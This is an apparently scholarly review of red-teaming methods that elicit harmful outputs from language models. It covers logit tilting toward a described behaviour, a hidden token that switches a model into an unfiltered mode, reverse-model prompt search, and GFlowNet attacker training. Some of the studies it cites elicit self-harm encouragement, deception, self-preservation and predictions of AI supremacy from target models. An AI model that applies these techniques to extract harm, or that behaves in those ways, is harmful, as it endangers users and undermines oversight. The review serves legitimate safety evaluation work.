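The toy experiment used the prompt "This man is a", a small model (DistilGPT2) and a toxicity classifier, and counted an output as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning quickly reduced the probability of bad output, then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended with a much lower probability and almost the same average reward. Near the end of training, the target typically wrote a neutral noun twice, such as "contributor contributor", while the proposal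 kept the first noun and replaced the second with a vulgar word. The proposal was still finding failures close to the target's current outputs, but the repetition also shows that the toxicity reward did little for fluency.

Two larger experiments trained on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
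|---|---|---|
| Target | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Reward that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Test prompts × outputs per prompt | 10,000 × 5 | 2,500 × 4 |

In both experiments, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of bad output than standard reinforcement learning, although in the first the advantage appeared only where bad outputs were already rarest. It did so with half as many updates to the target, because the proposal used the rest of the sampling budget. A version without a learned proposal, which searched the target's own samples for bad outputs, did worse. RePULSe also seemed to make the target harder to attack with optimised prompt suffixes, but this test used only ten prompts.

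All of these models are small, and the result depends on training for long enough. When Zhao and colleagues weakened the penalty so that the target could keep improving for longer, RePULSe fell far behind baselines that had twice as many updates. They also expect the proposal to struggle when the original model rarely fails, because there are then few failures to learn from. A red-team tester working on a well-trained chatbot would face this problem.

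Another difficulty is that the reward was also low for nonsense and irrelevant text. Zhao and colleagues therefore set strict thresholds, which missed some bad outputs. A tester should replace the training reward with a harm score and drop the step that corrects the target, so the proposal is used only to search. Someone would then have to keep the proposal secure, since Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable one could do serious damage if it leaked.

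### Tilting towards a described behaviour: BLOOM-WILT

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) avoids both the look-ahead function and the proposal by using the target a second time. It conditions on a described behaviour, so token sampling does not use a score. The method extends BLOOM, an open-source auditing tool that starts from a short description of a behaviour. In BLOOM, the same auditor model invents scenarios, plays the user in conversations with the target and grades each transcript from 0 to 10.

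The main addition is LogitTilt. For every token of a reply, the program gets two predictions from the target. One is the ordinary prediction. For the other, the target also receives a system prompt s telling it to show the behaviour, and a short opening phrase π in the same spirit. Neither s nor π appears in the transcript. The program adds the log-probabilities,

zₜ = log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) + β log p(yₜ | s, x, π, y₍<ₜ₎)

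and samples the next token with probability proportional to e^(zₜ). This β multiplies a log-probability, so its values aren't comparable with those in the first table.

Suppose the ordinary prediction gives a comforting word a probability of 98% and a cruel one 2%, and the behaviour prompt changes these to 10% and 90%. With β = 1.5, the cruel word's probability becomes 36%, and with β = 3 it becomes 94%. To become likely, a word needs enough probability under both predictions. Classifier-free guidance instead subtracts the ordinary prediction from the conditioned one, so it can favour a word because it is unusual.

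A probability floor removes any token to which the ordinary prediction gives a probability below one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). If no token passes, the program takes the most probable one. LogitTilt will therefore never find a severe failure that depends on a token with a probability of one in a million, even though the target could produce it.

The full method, WILT, also adapts the prompts. After each round, the auditor sees the scores and strategies of earlier attempts at the same scenario and revises its approach. The judge is instructed to give a lower score if the auditor simply told the target to misbehave.

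Skapars and Manino tested four small models: Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Seven of the eight behaviours were harmful: racial bias, political bias, reinforcing delusions, encouraging self-harm, dangerous medical advice, strategic deception and self-preservation. The eighth, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, was a harmless control. Each combination used 100 scenarios with three turns each. The baseline, best-of-8, had the same computing time as LogitTilt and WILT, which ran for five rounds.

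The table gives the results for self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B, with β = 1.5 for the last two rows. *Behaviour presence* is the average judge score as a percentage, so 51% doesn't mean that 51% of transcripts were harmful. In practice, scores start at 1, so a model that never shows the behaviour gets about 10%. The last two columns show how probable the transcript's tokens are under the unmodified target.

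| Method | Behaviour presence | Mean token probability | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 23.5% | 50.4% | 26.8% |
| Best-of-8 | 51.0% | 51.1% | 27.5% |
| Revised prompts only | 66.2% | 51.4% | 27.6% |
| LogitTilt only | 99.5% | 54.4% | 37.1% |
| WILT | 100.0% | 56.0% | 40.0% |

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-graded the same transcripts, WILT scored 94.1% and best-of-8 scored 44.3%, so the gap doesn't depend on one judge. A single one-turn attempt with LogitTilt did about as well as eight rounds of ordinary three-turn conversations.

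Sampling from the behaviour prompt alone, with no floor, gave a presence of 99.0%, but the geometric mean fell to 13.4%. The prompt is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, and mixing in the ordinary prediction keeps the wording close to what the target would normally write.

WILT beat best-of-8 in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. Both exceptions involved Gemma-4-E4B. One was self-harm, where WILT scored 32.2% and best-of-8 scored 34.6%, possibly because Gemma sometimes refused even under the behaviour prompt. Best-of-8 made Qwen look much safer than Llama on self-harm, at 51.0% against 83.3%, but both scored about 100% under WILT. These scores measure how easily testers can elicit a behaviour, so two models with equal scores may still fail at very different rates in ordinary use.

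### How plausible are the tilted transcripts?

Skapars and Manino state that WILT reaches 100% without lowering the probability of the output. This is true of the quantity they measure, the average token probability under the unmodified target, but partly because of how they select transcripts. They keep one transcript per scenario, and their selection rule requires the average token probability to be at least as high as for best-of-8.

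The mixing rule also inflates the mean token probability by making sampling less random. If the behaviour prompt had no effect, the two predictions would be identical and the rule would raise each probability to the power 1 + β. With β = 1.5, a 60–40 choice between two words would become 73–27. Skapars and Manino raised the sampling temperature to compensate. The mean token probability fell to 51.6%, almost the same as ordinary sampling in that comparison (51.4%), while behaviour presence stayed at 97.6%. So most of the gain in mean token probability comes from the reduced randomness, but the elicitation doesn't depend on it.

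Even a fair average does not give the probability of a whole reply, which is the product of all its token probabilities. A 100-token reply with a geometric mean of 37.1% has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³. At 27.5%, the figure for best-of-8, it is about 10⁻⁵⁶. Both are tiny because any particular long text is improbable, including a harmless one. The risk depends on the combined probability of all replies that show the behaviour, which cannot be calculated from the token probabilities of one transcript.

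An average can also hide the few words that turn a reply from harmless to harmful. For example, a reply could have 95 tokens with a probability of 57% each and five decisive tokens with a probability of 2% each. Its mean token probability would be 54%, about the same as LogitTilt's, but the target would have only about a three-in-a-billion chance of producing all five decisive tokens. The floor would allow all five. The lowest token probability that Skapars and Manino report for LogitTilt is 0.013%, just above the floor.

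A test that counted ordinary samples gives better evidence. The target gave one reply to each auditor message with LogitTilt, then an increasing number of ordinary replies to the same messages until the best of them scored as high on average as the single tilted one. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this took between 11 and 898 ordinary replies, with a median of 48.5. Comparable behaviour therefore occurs in ordinary sampling, at least in response to those messages, and isn't an artefact of the tilt. The highest count, 898, was for self-harm in Qwen, which also had the most striking headline result.

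These counts compare averages over 100 scenarios, so they aren't failure rates, and some scenarios may need far more samples than others. They cover one reply, whereas the 99.5% comes from conversations with three. They also show that a rise in score is a poor guide to how rare such replies are. In Qwen, LogitTilt raised the scores for political bias and self-harm by similar amounts (48 and 44 points), but matching those scores took 63 ordinary replies for political bias and 898 for self-harm.

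The high-scoring replies from ordinary sampling also differed from LogitTilt's, and LogitTilt assigned them no higher probability than an earlier ordinary reply. An exact tilt by harm score would have raised the probability of all equally harmful replies by the same factor. LogitTilt favours failures that resemble the target's response to the behaviour prompt, so a tester who reads only its transcripts may miss the failure's usual forms.

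## What has conditioning on harm found in language models?

BLOOM-WILT steers a target with a written description of the behaviour, without retraining it. Other researchers have trained models to respond to a harmful label, or trained attackers to write prompts that lead to harmful answers. None of the studies below lets a tester request a particular harm score, so each study's findings depend on what the researchers used instead.

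### A label for harmful answers

In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues measured how reliably hidden strings called magic tokens switch one model between positive (lawful and helpful), negative (unfiltered) and refusing modes.

Si and colleagues used the base model, Qwen3-8B, to generate all the safety training data. For each prompt in a public safety dataset, they asked it for all three kinds of answer at once. They trained the English version on 10,977 prompts with three answers each, plus 39,792 ordinary chat examples. A Chinese version used 16,521 prompts. Training used the ordinary next-token loss, with the mode in place of a score.

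The label records the kind of answer the researchers asked for, whereas the score in reward conditioning rates the answer itself. No classifier checked whether the answers matched their labels. The researchers also told Qwen3-8B to respond normally to harmless prompts. Any harmless answer it wrote when asked for a negative one still carried the negative label, and a model that learned the data perfectly would reproduce this mismatch.

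Si and colleagues tested the English version on five sets totalling 4,714 prompts. A separate classifier sorted the answers, and its results matched a manual review in 97.5% of 2,540 cases. The table gives the average over the five sets.

| Mode requested | Positive answers | Negative answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Negative | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

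The negative mode was the least reliable of the three. It gave negative answers to 87% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but to only 50% of those in XSTest, partly because 250 of XSTest's 450 prompts are safe. On the 200 unsafe prompts, the rate was 71%. These rates imply about 225 negative answers across XSTest, of which 142 were to unsafe prompts and about 83 were to safe ones. The mode therefore answered a third of the safe prompts negatively, which is hard to reconcile with Si and colleagues' conclusion that it allows red-teaming "without indiscriminate harm generation".

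### Why incomplete control matters

A tester might read the 71% as a measure of the model and conclude that it stays safe on 29% of unsafe prompts even at its worst. That doesn't follow, because the rate is a product of two numbers:

elicited failure rate = share of answers that follow the request × share of those that are harmful

A 71% rate of harmful answers could mean that the model always follows the request for harm but succeeds only 71% of the time, or that it follows the request 71% of the time and always succeeds. The first case suggests that the model lacks some harmful knowledge or willingness, while the second shows only that the string requesting harm has a weak effect. If the rate falls to 50% after retraining, the model may have become safer, or the string may have lost some of its effect. Running the negative mode on training prompts whose negative answers are known to be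 harmful could separate the two explanations, since failures there would suggest that the string is weak.

The sampling settings may also have lowered the rate. Si and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a cut-off of 60%, which samples only from the most probable tokens that together reach 60% probability. If one possible first word has a 65% chance and starts a harmless reply, and another has a 35% chance and starts a harmful one, the model always picks the first. A prompt with a 35% chance of a harmful answer then counts as safe.

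The first token seems to carry some information about the kind of answer that follows. Si and colleagues grouped the model's first-token predictions by kind of answer and measured how well the groups separated, on a scale from −1 to 1. The trained model scored 0.131 and the original Qwen3-8B scored 0.033. A score of 0.131 still means a lot of overlap, although they describe the groups as well separated.

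These failures would rarely arise in normal use, since ordinary users never get the negative string. In a test of a version trained on both languages, the model stayed mostly safe when the string was wrong or the system prompt was missing, though its safety score fell from 97.5 to 90.8 with a wrong string and 94.0 with no system prompt. The closest figure to ordinary behaviour is the 0.6% in positive mode, which came entirely from one set of jailbreak prompts, where the rate was 3%. The negative mode therefore shows what Qwen3-8B can write when it is instructed to be harmful. Whether a specially trained copy represents the deployed model is a separate question. Si and colleagues kept the model private because of this mode and released a version without it.

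### Prompts conditioned on an exact answer

Testers can also fix the answer and look for prompts that lead to it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt x given an answer y is

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x)

so a prompt ranks high if it is both common and likely to produce the answer. In 2023, Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, sampled such prompts with a model that writes backwards. *BayesPrompt* (2026) describes how such a model trains from scratch on text in reverse order and predicts each token from the ones after it. A tester gives it a toxic sentence, and it writes text that could have come before.

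A perfect reverse model would sample exactly from p(x | y) for its training text, learning what tends to precede a sentence there, but the target may respond differently. Pfau and colleagues therefore used the reverse model to guide a search and checked the candidate prompts against the target, Pythia-160m. Their prompts made the toxic sentences more probable than prompts from GCG, the leading attack at the time, did, and transferred better to Llama 2. Pythia-160m is very small and has no chat training, and conditioning on one exact sentence is a narrow test because a model would probably express the same idea to a real user in other words.

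*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) addressed both limitations. Its attacker learns from the specific target's own replies, and a further training stage rewards prompts that make the desired output more probable under that target. The condition can also be a rubric describing a behaviour, so the output no longer has to match exact wording. To increase variety, each round of training looks for prompts that earlier rounds missed. The paper reports a 100% success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and an 85% rate for eliciting hallucinations. Both rates are for prompts optimised against the target, so they show that such prompts can be found, but not how often anyone would type one.

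### Prompts sampled in proportion to their reward

With a judge, the tester doesn't need to specify an answer at all. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues trained an attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward R:

R(x) = exp[ (1/β) × averageᵧ log h(x, y) ] × p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

Here h(x, y) is the judge's probability that the target's reply y is toxic, and p_ref(x) is the probability of the prompt under the attacker's original model. The p_ref(x) factor keeps the prompts fluent. This is tilted sampling applied to prompts, but unlike in the previous section, a small β means a strong tilt.

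Sampling in proportion to reward preserves variety that maximising reward can lose. Suppose four prompts take different approaches and have rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Proportional sampling uses them 33%, 33%, 30% and 4% of the time. An attacker that maximises average reward drops the 0.8 prompt, and it may also drop one of the 0.9 prompts, because using one earns the same average reward as using both.

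Lee and colleagues tested REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, with a penalty for straying from the original model, and it still settled on a single prompt. The penalty should prevent this, because the best policy under it spreads its probability across prompts according to their reward. REINFORCE probably failed because it learned only from its own latest prompts, so once it stopped writing a certain kind of prompt, it got no further evidence that that kind worked.

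Lee and colleagues instead trained their attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, using the loss

loss(x) = [log Z + log q(x) − log R(x)]²

where q(x) is the attacker's probability of writing the prompt and Z is a constant that it also learns. The loss is zero for every prompt only when q(x) = R(x) / Z, which is proportional sampling. It works on any prompt, whoever wrote it and whenever, so about half of the training prompts came from a store of earlier attempts. If the attacker has almost stopped writing a successful prompt, the loss on the stored copy pushes its probability back up.

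Averaging the logarithm of the toxicity teaches the attacker to write prompts that reliably draw toxic replies. With β = 0.1, one of the values Lee and colleagues tried, a prompt whose replies all have a toxicity of 0.99 gets a first factor of 0.90. If half the replies have a toxicity of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the factor is about one in ten billion. Rewarding reliability reduces the problem of lucky successes, but it also means that the attacker will almost never write a prompt that draws a severe answer only once in a thousand tries.

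The fluency factor can also distort the search. Three example prompts were all grammatical and had nearly the same high toxicity, but the shortest had a fluency factor more than 10²⁴ times as large as either of the others. Part of this gap is probably due to length, because every extra word lowers a prompt's probability.

### How well proportional sampling works

In the first results, proportional sampling alone found many varied attacks on older models but did much worse on targets with safety training, where few prompts earn a high reward. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected all the first-stage prompts that passed one threshold for toxicity and another for fluency, then retrained the original attacker to imitate them. This stage conditions on passing the thresholds, so a prompt just above them counts as much as the worst one.

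The table shows the share of 1,024 prompts that drew toxic replies. The attackers trained only against Gemma-2b-it, and the other columns show how well their prompts transferred.

| Attacker training | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
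| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate on Gemma, 98.5%, but its prompts were almost identical, so that rate counts nearly the same failure over and over. A tester who compared only success rates would choose the attacker that had found the fewest distinct failures. The two-stage attacker found many different failures, and more of its prompts also worked on other models. In another test, 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat drew harmful replies from GPT-4o.

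The example prompts are fluent but openly ask for help with crimes, so the results are most relevant to deliberate misuse. The fluency factor doesn't measure how often people send such requests. The second stage also gives every selected prompt equal weight, so the attacker's output doesn't show which prompts are common.

Proportional sampling doesn't guarantee variety in practice either. Yun and colleagues found in *Active Attacks* that GFlowNet attackers still concentrate on a few easy kinds of attack. Three sample prompts from one such attacker all asked how to find a particular person's home or location. To counter this, they train the target at regular intervals to refuse the prompts found so far, then reset the attacker and start again. The easy attacks stop earning a reward, so the attacker has to find others.

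They then tested each attacker against a target trained to refuse the other attacker's prompts. The new attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time and the plain GFlowNet attacker 0.07%. These rates come from different targets, although the abstract presents them as a rise from one to the other. The comparison is still good evidence that the new method covers most of what the old one finds, but not the reverse. The new method added only 6% to the training time. Since the later rounds attack a modified target, a tester should run the collected prompts on the original model before reporting them as its failures.

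Unstable training is another problem. The constant Z is hard to estimate when the judge's scores are noisy. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating it by comparing prompts in pairs. Under proportional sampling, log q(x₁) − log q(x₂) must equal log R(x₁) − log R(x₂), because Z cancels out. *GFlowRL* (2026) also removes the Z term. It beat the strongest earlier method by 2.4 percentage points on AdvBench and 4.5 on HarmBench, while a similar method that kept the term failed to converge.

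### Searching for categories of ordinary queries

A prompt that causes a failure is of limited use for predicting ordinary behaviour if nobody will ever send it. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for categories of queries, such as questions about dogs written in English. If many different queries in a category cause the same failure, users may run into it without attacking the model. The work was done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

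To keep the queries realistic, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million real user queries from public datasets and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to describe each with ten attributes, such as topic, tone and format. They then trained two models on this data, one to write plausible categories and the other to write queries that fit a given category.

The search looks for violations of 12 principles from an earlier version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's list of rules for its models. The principles cover racism, sexism, religious discrimination, abuse, cruelty, illegal activity, unethical behaviour, conspiracy theories, AI supremacy, self-preservation, and claims to have a body or a life history. The seven target models, all released in 2024 or 2025, are Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4.1-Mini, Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

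For each principle, a separate judge scores how badly an answer violates it. Only differences between scores have a fixed meaning. If one query-answer pair scores 3 points higher than another, the judge gives a 95% chance that the first is worse. A category's score is the average over 16 queries.

One of the two search methods, Query-Category Iteration, comes close to reward-conditioned generation:

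1. Sample 240 categories, write one query for each, and keep the five queries whose answers score highest.
2. Show Claude 3.7 Sonnet these queries with their answers and scores, and ask which attributes they share. The shared attributes form a new category.
3. Write new queries from different subsets of these attributes and from some random categories, update the top five, and go back to step 2.

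Using subsets helps isolate the attributes that matter, because queries with irrelevant attributes removed should still score high. The language model proposes each category after seeing high-scoring examples, but never receives a target score. The other method, Category-Level RL, trains the category writer with reinforcement learning.

The baseline drew random categories from the untrained category writer. Each method could send 102,400 queries to the target, and the table shows the average score of the best category over three runs.

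| Principle | Target | Random categories | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy | Llama | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| AI supremacy | GPT-4.1-Mini | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Illegal activity | Llama | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Illegal activity | GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Religious discrimination | Llama | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| Religious discrimination | GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

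Both methods beat the baseline on all 12 principles for Llama, and on every principle tested for Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4.1-Mini. Query-Category Iteration needed fewer queries to find good categories, while Category-Level RL usually reached slightly higher final scores. Each principle has its own judge, so a 10 for AI supremacy isn't comparable with a 10 for another principle, and the scores are not failure rates.

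The comparison also provides little evidence about innocent queries, because it allowed queries that asked for bad behaviour outright. In one run of Category-Level RL targeting abuse by GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, the best category consisted of queries telling the assistant to be rude and aggressive in Spanish. It scored 9.1, compared with −1.5 for the best random category.

To find more surprising failures, Rahn and colleagues added a filter that gives the lowest possible reward to any query that asks too openly for a violation. They report examples rather than rates. GPT-4.1-Mini often included illegal weapons in lists of prison survival items. Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes when asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal. Llama often predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese about the far future.

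These queries are much closer to normal use than the GFlowNet attackers' prompts, and a curious user could easily send one. Some other examples are less convincing. Claude Sonnet 4 "violated" the principle about life history by describing a childhood in China, but the user had asked for an informal essay about the Spring Festival, which many people would expect to be in the first person.

How often users would see a failure depends on both how common the category of query is and how often it causes the failure. Suppose a service gets 100 million queries a day, one in a million falls into a category, and half of those cause a violation. That makes 50 violations a day. If an extra attribute raises the violation rate to 90% but makes the category ten times rarer, the number falls to 9. The search would still choose the narrower category, because the score doesn't depend on how common the queries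 are. Category-Level RL is especially prone to this, and some of its best categories had ten or more attributes. Testers could estimate a category's frequency from the 1.4 million real queries, but a one-in-a-million category would match only one or two of them.

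## Can a model be asked for worse output than its training data contain?

None of the red-teaming studies on language models let a tester request a specific harm score. A model that takes a score as input would allow this, even for scores higher than any in its training data. If the worst answer in that data scored 9, the tester could request a 10, but the model's training gives little reason to expect an answer that harmful.

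### Scores with no examples

Training on scored answers minimises the sum of −log q(y | x, s) over all the examples, where q(y | x, s) is the probability the model assigns to the answer y given the prompt x and the score s. If no example has a score of 10, no term in the sum contains q(y | x, 10). Two models can therefore make the same predictions at every score in the data, and so have the same loss, while one responds to a request for a score of 10 with severely harmful text and the other with harmless text. The response a tester gets depends on the network's architecture and on details of the training, such as the initial weights.

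A tester cannot use discrete tokens to request output worse than the training data. Korbak and colleagues' model has one token for bad text, and Quark has one for its worst band. A tester could add another token, but without training examples its embedding would keep its arbitrary starting value. The Decision Transformer accepts any number, and a request for 10 reaches the network as a vector slightly further along the same line as the vectors for 5 and 9. The network can process this vector, but its output is an extrapolation from lower scores.

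A forum post, *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, presents code that adds this kind of numerical request to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-J. It lists out-of-range requests, such as asking for a reward of 2 when the highest in training was 1, as a possible advantage. The post raises the question of whether this would give better results but reports no test.

The answer partly depends on why the requested score is missing from the training data. If the target very rarely produces an output that scores 10, the conditional distribution p(y | x, 10) exists, but the model has had no chance to learn it. If the judge's scale stops at 10 and the tester asks for 11, no output has that score, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero and no response is correct.

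It can also be unclear what a higher score means. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) contrasts a reward for having a cat in the camera frame, which corresponds to a clear condition, with a reward for how beautiful people find an image, which doesn't. Harm scores are usually more like the beauty score. If a model has seen examples scored 5 and 9 and is asked for a 10, it might make the text more dangerous, or it might exaggerate something else the high-scoring examples shared, such as swearing.

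### How rare failures drop out of the data

Suppose the target in the running example also has an answer that scores 10, with a probability of one in a million. If a tester scores 1,000 samples for the prompt, the chance that at least one is a 10 is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the training data will contain no 10 at all. But if users send the prompt 100 million times, the target will give that answer about 100 times. The tester would need about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

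One example is unlikely to be enough to learn from. Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on a small maze in which an agent earns a reward at a door only if it picked up a key two rooms earlier. They trained it on runs of random actions, 3.1% of which succeeded. With 1,000 runs, about 31 of them successful, the model succeeded 71.8% of the time when they requested success. With 10,000 runs, about 310 of them successful, this rose to 94.6%. Collecting 31 examples of a one-in-a-million answer would take about 31 million scored samples. Language would probably need more examples than this maze, because the same failure can take many more forms.

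A tester can also ask for a score of 9 or more, which the training data do contain. A model that conditioned exactly on this request would produce a 10 about once in 1,000 outputs, instead of once in a million. But if the training data contain no 10s, the model can produce one only by generalising from the 9s, so this approach depends on extrapolation too.

### When does a request produce the requested score?

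Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give conditions under which a request for a certain return (the sum of a run's rewards) comes close to producing it. They assume unlimited data, a model flexible enough to learn the exact conditional distribution, and rewards between 0 and 1. Their theorem has three conditions:

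1. **Coverage.** From every starting state, the policy that generated the data achieves the requested return with a probability of at least α, which must be above zero.
2. **Near-determinism.** For every state and action, the probability that the reward or the next state differs from a fixed outcome is at most ε.
3. **Consistency.** After each step, the program subtracts the reward from the request, so the request always equals the return still to come.

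For runs of H steps, the theorem then guarantees that

average requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give examples where the shortfall is as large as this bound, up to a constant factor.

The theorem can be applied to harm scores by treating the prompt as the starting state and each token as an action. The reward is zero until the answer is complete, and then equals the harm score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Adding a token to a text always has the same result, so ε is zero if the judge always gives the same answer the same score. The bound is then zero for any α above zero. In theory, with unlimited data, requesting a score can therefore produce even a one-in-a-million failure. If the target never produces an answer with the requested score, α is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

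Coverage must hold for every starting state, which here means every prompt. A dataset could contain thousands of outputs scored 9 but none for a particular prompt. Requesting a 9 on that prompt is also extrapolation, although the model can draw on failures it saw on other prompts. Testers would probably rely on this kind of extrapolation more often than on requests for unseen scores.

An inconsistent judge weakens the guarantee quickly. Suppose the judge gives an unexpected score 1% of the time, and the requested score has a base probability of 0.1%. Then ε/α is 10, so the bound is above 10 even for a one-token answer. The shortfall can't be larger than 1 on this scale, so the bound guarantees nothing. The request might still work, but the theorem is useful only if the judge's errors are much rarer than the failure.

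With limited data, rarity matters even if the judge is perfect. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a second bound, on how much worse a model trained on N runs does than one trained on unlimited data. The part that depends on N is proportional to

1 / (α × N^(1/4))

All else equal, if a failure is ten times rarer, keeping this part of the bound the same takes 10,000 times as much data. Since this is an upper bound, the real requirement may be much lower.

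Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct a task in which conditioning needs an enormous amount of data even though nothing is random except the original policy's choices. The first action leads to one of two branches, and the run lasts H steps. In the better branch, the original policy has a 10% chance at each step of taking an action that earns 1 point. In the worse branch, it has a 50% chance at each step of taking an action that earns half a point. They show that for any whole-number return k below H/2, the worse branch is more likely to have produced it, by a factor of 2.5^k. This factor is about 98 for a return of 5, so a model asked for 5 chooses the worse branch nearly every time. Only a request above H/2 favours the better branch, and in runs of 20 steps, such a return appears in the data less than once in 10 billion runs.

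Severe harm in text could have the same structure. If an answer becomes severe only after six successive choices, each with a 10% chance, its probability is one in a million. The most common way to reach a moderate score may be different, such as a rude tone. Requests for a score of 5 would then produce rude answers, and a tester who gradually raised the requested score might never see the beginning of the severe answer.

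### Combining the worst parts of different answers

A model might exceed its data by joining the best part of one recorded run to the best part of another, which researchers call stitching. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* that ordinary conditioning cannot do this. The initial request has to be a return that the original policy can achieve, and the program then subtracts each reward received. The request at every step is therefore limited to the remaining return of some run the original policy could have produced, so the resulting run is no better than the best run in the data.

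Their example has one state, three actions and three steps. The data contain runs with returns of 75, 80 and 81, so these are the only valid requests. Requesting 81 makes the model repeat the best run, which takes the second action three times. But taking the second action once and the third action twice would earn more than 81. No recorded run does this, so no valid request leads to it.

Liu and colleagues solve this by dropping the consistency rule. At each step, their method looks up the highest remaining return among all recorded runs that passed through the current state at that step, and requests it. In the example, the method first follows the 81 run. At the second step, a different run has the highest remaining return, so it switches to the third action. Liu and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this policy is always at least as good as any policy that follows the consistency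 rule. In tasks too large for a lookup table, a second model estimates the highest remaining return.

Chen and colleagues had used a similar idea to find shortest paths in a graph. They trained a model only on random walks. At each node, they had the model generate the largest possible return before choosing the next move. This produced optimal paths, even though the training data contained no expert demonstrations.

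The remedy probably does little for a single written answer. In the three-step example, switching works because all the runs pass through the same state. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so two answers share a state only until their first different token. After that, the highest score a lookup can find belongs to a recorded answer with exactly the same opening, so the requested score can never exceed that of the worst answer in the data. A neural network may still treat similar passages as interchangeable and join the start of one harmful answer to the end of another, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

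Liu and colleagues also assume that requests stay within the data. They show that valid requests cannot exceed the best run, but not what happens if a user makes a request outside the data.

### What happens when the request is too high

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested requests for higher returns than the data contain on simulated walking robots. They compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives the current state and the average reward it should earn per remaining step. RvS's return rose with the request up to roughly the highest return in the data. Beyond that point, its performance fell sharply on the dataset with mostly poor runs. On the two better datasets, it stayed reliable when asked for high returns. The Decision Transformer didn't collapse on any of the three.

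They suspected that the Decision Transformer's performance held steady because it receives the requested return as a separate token, to which its attention layers can give little weight. To check this, they merged each return with the state into a single token, so that the attention layers could no longer give the return little weight on its own. Performance then followed the requested return closely and dropped quickly once the request left the range of the data.

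As a tester raises the requested harm score step by step, measured harm may peak and then fall, or it may level off. Neither result shows that the target can't behave worse. If harm peaks at a request of 9, the peak may only mark the highest score in the training data. If harm levels off, the model may have stopped responding to the requested score.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared requests for 0.8 and 1.0 times the highest return in the data, and for 1.0 and 2.0 times an expert's return. No single request was best for RvS. On the walker datasets, 0.8 times the highest return worked best on one and 1.0 times on the other two. So even a request inside the data's range can be too high, presumably because few examples are near the top.

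Their remedy has two parts. One shows the model high-return runs more often. The program sorts the runs into 20 bins by return and chooses a bin with a probability proportional to

[f / (f + λ)] × e^(−|r̄ − r*| / κ)

where f is the share of runs in the bin, r̄ is their average return and r* is the highest return in the data. A smaller κ favours high returns more strongly, and λ controls how closely the result follows the original distribution. This keeps some low-return runs in training, so the model can still learn from them.

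The other part teaches the model to respond to excessive requests by imitating the best runs it has seen. The program takes runs from the top 5% and raises their return labels to at least the highest return in the data, but leaves the actions unchanged. It then penalizes the model more the further its actions are from the recorded ones.

The table shows results when the model was always asked for the expert's return, on a scale where an expert scores 100. The replay datasets contain more poor runs than the other datasets.

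| Task and dataset | RvS | RvS with the remedy | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
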